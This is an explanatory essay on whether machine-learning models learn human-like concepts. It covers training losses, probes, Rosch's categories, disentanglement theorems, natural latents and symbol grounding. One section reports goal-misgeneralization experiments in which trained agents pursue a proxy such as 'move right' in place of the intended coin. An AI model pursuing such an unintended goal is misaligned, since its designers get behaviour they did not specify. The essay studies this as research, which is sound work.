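# Why machine-learning systems represent the world differently from humans

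## Objectives, features and concepts: the background

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Programmers choose the program's general form, which includes a very large number of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the outputs score well on the examples. Programmers do not write rules for recognising a dog or finishing a sentence. Most current models, including the large language models behind chatbots, are artificial neural networks, in which the adjustable numbers link many simple units arranged in layers. Researchers in cognitive science, philosophy and interpretability (the study of the inner workings of trained models) investigate how far the computation inside such a network resembles the way people divide up the world. The question also matters in practice, because people describe, check and correct these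 systems in human words, and a word such as "safe" is of little use for this if nothing inside the model corresponds to it.

### How training works

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes the network's units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. With enough neurons, a network of this kind can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so what it computes depends far more on its weights than on its general form.

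To set the weights, training needs an objective, also called a loss function: a formula that scores the model's outputs, with lower scores being better. For a language model the task is to predict the next word of a text. (Strictly, the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one.) The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the text itself supplies the right answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, write the loss at one position as

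L = −Σ y(w) ln ŷ(w), summed over all words w in the vocabulary,

where ŷ(w) is the probability that the model gave to word w, and y(w) is 1 for the word that actually came next and 0 for every other word. The zeros cancel all the terms but one, which leaves L = −ln ŷ(next word).

Suppose the model is given the textbook's sentence "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers" up to the word "by", and assigns "flowers" a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight in the network, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the step raises the probability of "flowers" to 0.25, the loss falls to −ln 0.25 = 1.39. Training repeats this over an enormous body of text,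 averaging the loss over many positions before each step.

The last layer produces a score for each word, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The slope of the loss with respect to a word's score is ŷ(w) − y(w). For "flowers" this is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the training step raises its score. For a wrong word with a probability of 0.05, the slope is +0.05, so the step lowers its score slightly. To raise the probability of "flowers" from 0.2 to 0.25, its score must increase by about 0.29 relative to the scores of the other words.

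The formula represents "flowers" as a position in a list, and no term in the calculation refers to the word's meaning. If someone consistently replaced each word in the training text with its own arbitrary code number, every loss and gradient step would stay the same. The loss also doesn't depend on how close in meaning the model's other predictions are to the correct word. At this position it would be 1.61 whether the model spread the remaining 0.8 probability over "blossoms" and "petals" or put it on "carburettors".

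An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled, but its loss commonly has the same form as a language model's, with labels in place of next words. As Freiesleben points out, whether mistaking a leopard for a cheetah counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for an elephant depends on the loss function someone chooses, and a simple count of errors treats both alike. Chatbots also go through later stages of training. Jurafsky and Martin describe one stage that uses instructions paired with good responses, and another in which people mark the better of two responses and training makes the preferred one more likely. Human judgment shapes the result through the data, but the reasons behind a preference are not part of the loss formula.

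Next-word prediction is still central to building these systems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that the many other methods in use mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, a process he calls "much simpler and less interpretable". Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a loss of 1.61 is a perplexity of 5, the uncertainty of an even choice among five words, and a loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4. Using figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The predictors are improving quickly, but the loss does not measure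 whether the computation behind their predictions has moved closer to human concepts or further away.

### Looking inside: features, probes and interventions

When a trained network runs on an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation (in a language model, one for each token). The list of activations that stands for a word, an image or some other item is that item's embedding. An embedding can be treated as a point in space, so that two items can be near each other or far apart. In a language model, the first embedding of each word is a row of weights, which training adjusts along with all the other weights. The resulting embeddings are, in Jurafsky and Martin's words, those "most successful at predicting upcoming words".

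A feature is a property of the input that a network's activations track and its later computation uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Being about flowers could be a feature, and so could a pattern of punctuation and word order that nobody has noticed. A feature can be spread across several neurons. One proposal, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activation.

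The definition has two parts, tracking and use, which need different tests. Freiesleben makes the same division when setting conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. For example, a part that represented addition would be active whenever the network added, and without it the network would fail at sums it could do before.

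For tracking, the usual tool is a probe: a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. For use, it is an intervention, which means changing an activation or a weight and watching what happens to the output. A toy case shows how the two can disagree. Let a network that rates film reviews have two neurons in its last layer before the output. The activation of one, a₁, follows how favourable the review is, and the activation of the other, a₂, follows how long it is. Let the output be 3a₁ + 0a₂. A probe will read the length of the review from these activations without error, since a₂ carries it. But a₂ has a weight of zero, so setting it to any value whatever leaves the output unchanged. The information is present and the network makes no use of it. Setting a₁ to zero, by contrast, changes the rating. Real networks can carry a good deal of unused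 information, because the input contains it and the layers pass much of it along. A successful probe therefore shows that a property is there to be read and no more. (An intervention with no effect is weaker evidence than one with an effect, since other neurons may hold a copy of the same information.)

Another difficulty with probes is that the examples define the concept. Freiesleben illustrates this with testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The researcher collects images that show a concept and images that do not, runs them all through the network, and fits a simple classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction that separates them becomes the concept's vector. The researcher then adds or subtracts some of this vector from an image's activations to see whether the network's answer changes, so TCAV combines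 a probe with an intervention. If the concept is "basketball" and basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the vector may stand for "orange" instead, and nothing in the procedure will reveal the mistake. TCAV also cannot find a concept that people lack, because somebody has to supply the examples.

### What human concepts are like

A human concept, as the term is used here, is a shared way of grouping things that people use in reasoning and can usually name. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her collaborators showed that people's judgments do not fit an old view of categories, which Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, traces to Plato and Aristotle. On that view, every category has a strict boundary, so a thing either meets the conditions for being a bird or does not, and all birds are equally birds.

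Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied six everyday categories with 20 members each. Other people had already rated how good an example of its category each member was, a quality now called typicality. For furniture, the ranking ran from chair and sofa at the top to vase and telephone at the bottom. Rosch and Mervis then had 400 students list the attributes of the items. Four of the categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and two had none. Some of the shared attributes were unhelpful, such as "you eat it" for fruit. Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of category members that had it, then measured how well each item fitted its category by adding up the weights of its attributes. Items with high totals were also the ones that people rated as typical. This suggests that overlapping similarities hold a category like furniture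 together.

Typicality affects behaviour too. People are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than to confirm the same of a less typical bird. They will say that a penguin is "technically" a bird, but find the word odd for a robin. Lupyan reports that typicality also affects inference: people told that robins have a certain property in their blood extend it to all birds more readily than if they are told the same about penguins. People even find an equilateral triangle a better example of a triangle than a lopsided one, although triangles have a strict definition.

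Rosch's other main finding concerns levels of category. The same object is a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, and people overwhelmingly prefer the middle term. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called this the basic level. They asked students to list attributes for names at each level and kept those that at least six out of 20 people gave. "Furniture" yielded 3 attributes, names at the level of "chair" an average of 9.0, and names at the level of "kitchen chair" 10.3, so nearly all the increase came between furniture and chair. The pattern was even sharper when people described the body movements they make when using the objects. Furniture had 1 movement in common, chairs and other basic-level objects 11.7, and the most specific categories 12.3.

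Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), explained these patterns with two principles: categories give the most information for the least mental effort, and attributes in the perceived world come in clusters, as wings come with feathers more often than with fur. Rosch specified the perceived world because attributes depend on the perceiver, so even a good learner may not find the same clusters. Dogs detect structure in smells that people cannot, and an attribute such as "you eat on it", for a table, makes sense only to someone who knows about human activities. Categories also shift with knowledge. According to Lupyan, bird experts name the species as easily as they say "bird".

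Rosch also warned that typicality is a fact about judgments, which constrains theories of how minds represent categories but does not establish which theory is correct. Similarly, a network that ranks robins above penguins as typical birds matches human judgments, but many different mechanisms could produce that match.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of whether models "think in our concepts" tend to run together three separate claims:

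(a) The objective makes no reference to human concepts.

(b) The features that a network learns do not match human concepts.

(c) Even features that do match do not mean what our words mean.

Claim (a) is true of ordinary training, as the arithmetic above shows. Freiesleben mentions one deliberate exception, concept bottleneck models, which build human supervision of concepts into training. These models need data in which people have labelled the concepts, and such data normally do not exist.

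The claim of mismatch, (b), does not follow from this alone. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations, although no part of its objective favoured human-like play or activations. Probe results show that the information is present, but not whether the program uses it. They are still enough to show that training can produce something close to a human concept that the objective doesn't mention, presumably because the concept is useful for the task. Freiesleben rejects the opposite and equally common inference, that a network which does a human task must have acquired the human concepts for it, because many different properties of the input can support the same correct answer.

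Experiments can therefore test claim (b), which can hold to different degrees. Claim (c) is a different kind of claim. If a feature were active for every sentence people would call approving and for no others, it would be a perfect match by the standard of (b). But it would still be unclear whether the feature is about approval or only about patterns of words that go with it, given that the network has never approved of anything. More measurements of the same sort would not settle this, because the answer depends on what gives a word or an inner state its meaning. If (a) is granted, (b) and (c) remain to be tested.

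### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, the interpretability researcher behind TCAV, argued in a 2022 talk to the ICLR machine-learning conference, *Beyond interpretability*, that researchers should study AI systems as scientific objects and work towards a language for dealing with them. Much of the later work uses a picture Kim supplied the same year, in which two circles overlap. Circle H holds what humans know or have concepts for, and circle M holds the same for machines. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes three regions: the overlap, what only humans have (H − M), and what only machines have (M − H). The paper argues that most interpretability research has tried to fit all of M into the overlap, with limited success.

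Their example of something in M alone is a move that the program AlphaGo made in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move, the 37th of the game, astonished both Lee and the commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that a general concept that people have yet to work out may lie behind it. That is possible, but a surprising move is weak evidence for a concept because, as Schut and colleagues note, superhuman play can also come from sheer computing power or from new reasoning over knowledge that people already have.

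The picture simplifies the psychology, because circles have sharp edges while human categories have better and worse members. A feature could agree with people about robins and disagree about penguins. H, the set of human concepts, also grows as people learn new ones. Freiesleben counts a concept as human once a single person can use it and communicate about it. By that standard, "smartphone" is a recent arrival, and a machine concept could become a human one if somebody learned it. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words to help people learn machine concepts. They also doubt that the concepts humans and machines appear to share are really the same. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron in one of its text models whose activation tracked the positive or negative tone of a passage, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues expect the property it tracks to differ from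 human sentiment in systematic ways that the familiar name hides.

They assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, so their paper cannot be evidence for (b). But their worry about names affects how to gather such evidence. A researcher who starts from a list of human concepts and trains a probe for each can learn which of them a network's activations encode. This procedure does not estimate how much lies in M alone, however long the list is.

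## The theoretical argument from objectives, and the reply that good predictors should find our concepts

AlphaZero's activations carry human chess concepts that its objective never mentions, so the argument from objectives needs a careful form. It has four steps:

1. Training rewards a network for low loss and for nothing else.
2. Many different internal arrangements give the same loss.
3. Nothing in the loss selects, from among these, an arrangement whose features match human concepts.
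4. If a network's features do match human concepts, the match must therefore have some further cause.

A small calculation supports the second step. The earlier toy network that rates film reviews has activations a₁ (favourability) and a₂ (length), and it outputs 3a₁. Suppose a second network has activations b₁ = a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₁ − a₂, and outputs 1.5b₁ + 1.5b₂. The a₂ terms cancel, so its output is also 3a₁, and the two networks have the same loss on any set of reviews. But b₁ is highest for long, favourable reviews and b₂ is highest for short, favourable ones, so neither neuron tracks favourability alone.

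A probe that reads both neurons can still recover a₁, because b₁ + b₂ = 2a₁, and the output still depends on a₁. The example is therefore a problem for people who inspect neurons one at a time, but much less so for those who look for features spread over several neurons. Networks with equal outputs can also differ more deeply, by carrying out different computations.

The fourth step requires only that there be some further cause. Candidates include regularities in the data, the network's architecture, and the route that gradient steps take from the random starting weights. An inductive bias is anything, apart from fit to the data, that makes a learner favour some solutions over others.

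Part of this worry is older than modern networks. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In a passage that *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he wrote that such a programmer is "merely begging the question" and is the person most likely to be misled. He suggested calling the routine G0034 instead, and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

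The programmers McDermott described had at least written the routines they named, but researchers name parts of a trained network, such as the "sentiment neuron", only after training. His remedy still works, because researchers can remove the label and check whether someone who hasn't seen it would choose the same word from the neuron's behaviour.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, comes closer to the argument about objectives. Burrell gives three reasons why people cannot see how spam filters, credit scores and similar systems reach their results: companies keep the systems secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions, which does not match how people reason and interpret. Publishing the code and teaching people to read it would deal with only the first two. The third reason concerns how hard the process is to follow,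 and it is a weaker claim than saying that the system's features differ from human concepts. A network could use only human concepts, thousands of them at once with finely graded weights, and still be opaque in this third sense.

### A theorem about hidden factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) gave the third step a mathematical form in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. In unsupervised learning, a model receives data without labels. Suppose each picture in a collection is made by randomly choosing values for a few hidden factors, such as the size and brightness of a disc, and then turning those values into a picture with a fixed process. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in it. Many researchers had hoped that models could learn such representations from the pictures alone.

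The theorem covers any list z of at least two hidden factors that vary independently. For any such z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same probability distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every factor (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

The disc shows why. Let its size z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent, each following the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

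u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Each of these has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables. The same collection of pictures therefore has a second description, in which chance fixes u₁ ("large and bright") and u₂ ("large and dim"), and the process computes the size as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and the brightness as (u₁ − u₂)/√2 before drawing the disc. Both descriptions produce the same pictures equally often. A model given only the pictures cannot determine which description is true, and a representation that separates the factors of one description mixes those of the other. If the factors follow some other distribution, one can stretch each scale until it is normal, mix the factors in the same way, and undo the stretching. The group's later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*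 (2020), stresses that the result holds even with infinite data.

The theorem proves that a mismatch is possible and that data alone cannot rule it out in general. It gives no reason to expect the mixed representation more than the separated one. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit.

They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, comparing six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths and from 50 random starting points. The random start and the strength setting seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no dependable way to identify the well-disentangled models without the true labels. The underdetermination therefore appeared in practice too, since the same method trained on the same images could separate the factors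 better or worse depending on chance. But these were small models that summarised each simple image in ten numbers, so the result may not carry over to a large language model. The hidden factors in these image sets were also human concepts, because people had chosen what to vary, and nobody has such a list of factors for all the world's photographs or text.

### Training objectives and learned goals

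The word "objective" can lead to a mistake of the kind McDermott described, because it sounds like something the trained system wants. The mistake is easiest to make in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) acts in an environment and sometimes receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The AI-safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that the trained agent does not generally pursue reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and these need not include a representation of reward.

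*When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts Turner's view with that of the writer Gwern, who holds that reward really is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about whether "target" means the training algorithm's target or the resulting agent's. The training algorithm is designed to change weights in the direction of more reward, but it takes experiments to find out what the agent steers towards. *Two notions of a goal* adds that the difference is clearest when training stops before the agent goes into use, because from then on the agent only chooses actions. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, learns and chooses actions at the same time.

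Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this gap in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach.

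The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The designers had specified the reward correctly, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and the network's inductive biases favoured going right. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much better at going for the coin.

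An agent of this kind has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there. The actor reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The same reward had produced a different substitute for the coin in each part of the agent. The test also meets McDermott's standard for a name, because "move right" and "move to the wall" predict different behaviour and only the first fits what the actor did.

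In another of their games, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

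Later work shows that a little extra information can be enough for an agent to generalise to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun result, then spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the coin when it continued learning in the altered levels without any information about reward there.

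These experiments confirm that a perfectly good objective can leave open what a network learns. They are poor evidence for alien concepts, though. "Right", "yellow" and "key" are all human concepts, and the agents' mistake was to settle on a different one from the one their designers had in mind. (With the gem and the red line, a person would also have had to guess.)

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

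The main reply to the argument from objectives is that all four steps are right and the further cause is the world itself. The researcher John Wentworth starts from the idea that an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effect on a distant thermometer requires only a few quantities, such as its temperature. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts are short summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at approximately the same ones. A network that has to predict the world well would then find these concepts even though its loss doesn't mention them.

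This combines a claim about the world, a claim about people and a claim about learners, and any one could be false while the others are true. For instance, there might be short summaries of the world that people have mostly missed.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite as evidence that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. So few examples can't single out one meaning from all the possible ones, so babies must rule out most of them before hearing the word. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes teaching as passing on a small seed, which the listener's experience of a shared world grows into the full concept. Wentworth and Lorell also cite human-readable structure inside neural networks and measured similarities between different networks. The argument from babies is weaker when applied to networks, because a baby shares not only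 a world with the speaker but also a kind of brain, a body and an evolutionary history, while a network shares much less.

### Natural latents and the coin

Wentworth and Lorell set out to prove when translation between two sets of concepts must be possible. Their starting point is an observation of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have radically different internal structures. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of some observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, meaning a quantity that appears in the model but is not itself observed. They call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

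- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Both can hold approximately. If a system has many small parts, one groups them into chunks, each large enough to reveal the latent.

Suppose a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, but this bias is unknown, and the coin is flipped 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. Each batch will contain about 700 heads, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 14.5, so either batch alone will usually put the bias between 0.67 and 0.73. This is approximate redundancy, and it requires large chunks because a single flip would reveal almost nothing. The bias also satisfies mediation, because the flips are independent once it is known. Seeing 715 heads in the first batch is good evidence about the second for someone who does not know the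 bias, but no evidence for someone who does. The bias, to about the precision that 1,000 flips allow, is therefore a natural latent of the two batches.

The central theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. The proof of the exact case starts by fixing the value of Bob's latent, which makes the two batches independent. Alice's latent computed from the first batch is then independent of Alice's latent computed from the second. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary. Alice's latent therefore cannot vary once Bob's is fixed, so it is a function of Bob's.

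Conversely, among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones carry this guarantee. Bob can use the complete record of either batch as his latent, since knowing the record leaves nothing about that batch uncertain. For Alice's latent to follow from Bob's whatever he chooses, it must therefore follow from each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell also calculate how well an approximate case works. They assume that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and that Alice's concept is only which side came up more often in the first batch. Before any flips, the answer has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair toss. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, and most of it comes from coins with a bias close to 0.5. By the approximate version of the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about twice this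 uncertainty, 0.12 bits, about Alice's answer.

The translation does not work in reverse, because a coin that lands mostly heads could have a bias of 0.6 or 0.9. "Mostly heads" also fails the mediation condition, because even among such coins, a first batch with 900 heads predicts about 900 in the second.

Rosch's work on categories suggests that human concepts will differ in how well they meet these conditions. Here, an object's attributes are the observations and its category is the latent. Mediation fails for "furniture" because an object's attributes remain strongly linked even when we know it is furniture. For example, a piece of furniture with a seat probably also has a back. Knowing that the object is a chair accounts for far more of those links. If that is right, "chair" is a better candidate for a natural latent than "furniture", and an unusual piece of furniture, such as a telephone,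 is a poor guide to the category.

### What the latent theorems leave open

The guarantee depends on assumptions that a trained network may not satisfy. Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to the observations and agree on how to divide them into parts. A person and a language model do not assign the same probabilities to the next word of a text. They need to agree only on the observations in question, but ordinary training does not check that they do. Bob's latent must also account for everything that links the two parts, and nobody has shown that a real network's activations do this. For many systems, no natural latent exists, even approximately. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from each part separately and the parts are independent once its value is known.

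Even when all the conditions hold, Alice's concept can be a very complicated function of Bob's latent. If Bob stores the plain record of the flips, her concept can be computed by counting. It can still be computed in principle if he encrypts the record, but no simple probe would find it. The theorem therefore shows that the information is present, not that Bob's system uses it. Wentworth and Lorell have a less formal argument for expecting systems to use it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity somewhere between its input and its predictions would benefit from computing it. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

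The mathematics has moved on since their paper. There is a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent, which the separate parts need not determine. It is enough that once one part is known, the other adds nothing further about the latent. One reader illustrated this with a bathroom mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If each tells you all that the other could about the temperature, the temperature is a stochastic natural latent, although neither settles its exact value. A cruder variable, whether it is cold enough for these effects, does follow from either one. (This works only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.)

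Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a stochastic natural latent always comes with a nearby deterministic one of this cruder kind. A comment on their *$500 Bounty Problem* suggested the basic idea for a coin, which is to keep the part of the bias that the flips can settle and discard the more random remainder. In August 2025 they posted a general proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred and Jeremy found a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours of work, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. A new proof followed in August 2026. The result matters for experiments because stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, where one searches for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent.

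### Theorems about particular training objectives

Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners, and the theorem about them does not involve a loss function. Two results from 2026 instead start from actual training methods, and they add the kind of assumptions that Locatello's theorem shows are necessary.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) deals with next-word prediction. It assumes that a set of hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values, generates both a text so far, x, and its next word. A model that has learned to predict the next word then has an embedding f(x) of the form

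f(x) ≈ A · (the logarithms of the probabilities of each concept's values, given x) + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. In other words, each activation is a weighted sum of how probable the text makes each value of each concept.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the possible next words must be diverse enough. If the embedding has m numbers, there must be m + 1 words whose output weights differ from one another in m independent ways, which is plausible with a large vocabulary. Second, the text so far must almost completely determine the hidden concepts. This is much more doubtful, because a language model also has to make predictions after the opening words of a letter, when the letter's purpose is still unclear. The theorem also leaves the matrix A unknown. If the concepts have more values in total than the embedding has numbers, as in superposition, no linear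 probe can undo the mixing for every possible input.

LeJEPA trains a network without labels to give related inputs similar embeddings, while keeping the embeddings as a whole close to a normal distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that this method recovers the world's hidden variables, up to a linear transformation, for a broad class of worlds in which those variables change over time by fixed rules plus random noise. This does not contradict Locatello's theorem, which concerns separate pictures, because the way a scene changes provides extra information.

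Both results rule out cases in which a concept is present but encoded too nonlinearly for any simple probe to find. They don't resolve the ambiguity of the disc, because u₁ and u₂ are linear combinations of size and brightness. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* proposes preferring a division into parts that neither duplicate one another nor introduce anything absent from the original. This would seem to produce a tie for the disc, because u₁ and u₂ overlap no more than size and brightness do. Something else has to favour "size" over "large and bright", such as what people use the word for.

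### Observers, purposes and better concepts

The most direct objections to the natural abstraction hypothesis are also based on uses and senses. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two otherwise identical systems with the same goals, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. Only the first will form a concept of blue. A comment on Wentworth's post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that languages, cultures and academic fields differ even though people have nearly identical brains.

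A defender can reply that abstractions were always supposed to depend on the data, and that someone who has never seen snow will soon recognise it as a distinct kind of thing after moving north. This is a fair reply, but it narrows the hypothesis to the claim that learners should agree only where their observations and purposes overlap. How far those of a language model or an image classifier overlap with ours is still in dispute. An image classifier's labels, much like the camera, can determine which differences matter, and researchers can test this by varying the number of classes in training.

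Better prediction might also lead past human concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* discusses a chart by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah in which weak models use confused abstractions, stronger ones come closer to human concepts, and the strongest move on to concepts that people find alien. According to the essay, this probably varies with the kind of concept. There may be no better way to sort dogs, tables and other things people perceive directly than by the features people already use. In physics and mathematics, people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts with more useful ones, and a more capable system would probably continue to do so. The same probably goes for concepts invented for a special purpose, such as the pawn in chess, which nobody would think of without the game. These are informed guesses, which the essay doesn't support with measurements.

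A new theory can introduce new concepts without losing the old ones. Physicists who describe a gas as moving molecules can still work out its temperature, and Wentworth and Lorell use their theorem to explain why a good concept survives a change of theory. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new one makes the same predictions and accounts for all the links between those parts, then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. A system that predicts far more than people can would therefore still contain the information for "temperature". The theorem does not limit what else the system might contain, because it applies only to predictions on which the two theories agree.

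## Philosophical arguments about whether a model's features mean anything

An image classifier might use a pattern of activation that appears for all photographs of dogs and no others. According to claim (c), even this pattern may not mean "dog". Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle (here, the pattern of activation) from its content (what it represents). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" for both, so finding a vehicle can look like finding its content too.

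### The dictionary and the octopus

The classic argument for claim (c) comes from Harnad. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, where each entry leads only to more Chinese words. An adult might still manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient languages, by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language has neither. Harnad thought a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as the first-language learner. People can interpret its symbols as being about horses, but the meaning comes from the people, as it does with the words in a book.

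The argument assumes a strict definition of a symbol system, in which explicit rules combine tokens purely by their arbitrary shapes. Harnad did not think neural networks fitted this definition, but he used them in his solution. A network would learn which features of sensory input distinguish horses, and the name "horse" would attach to its output. If "stripes" were grounded in the same way, a system could define "zebra" as "horse & stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. But Harnad did not think that a horse detector alone means anything, because its output cannot yet combine with others into a statement such as "this is a horse". By this standard, the classifier's dog pattern is connected to dogs but does not yet mean "dog".

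Language models combine words very well, but a model that learns only from text has no senses. Its tokens are as arbitrary as Harnad's symbols. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that words used in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors, so the model's embeddings are not arbitrary. Harnad's premise that symbols are arbitrary therefore doesn't hold for embeddings. But the vectors are tied only to patterns in text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the grounding problem returns in a new form.

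Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed their argument at language models directly. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Their thought experiment goes as follows:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable.
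2. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It has never seen the islands or anything on them.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because A reads meaning into the replies.
4. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus can only send the sort of praise that B used to send.
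5. A bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. Their argument assumes that meaning connects language to something else, and that text does not contain enough information to recover the connection. Many of their opponents accept the first premise, which is a definition, but the second has testable consequences. When they asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, how to use some sticks to fend off a bear, it produced the answer "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible answers to such questions, which counts against the prediction that a system trained only on text would fail at them. However, this evidence is limited because chatbots also learn from people's ratings and often from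 images.

What counts as "only form" is also unclear. Bender and Koller concede that a large collection of computer code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, and that a system could learn something about meaning from these. They add that a developer would have to equip the system to recognise the tests. But ordinary text also contains questions with answers and reports of what happened when somebody tried something, so very little training text may be pure form in their sense.

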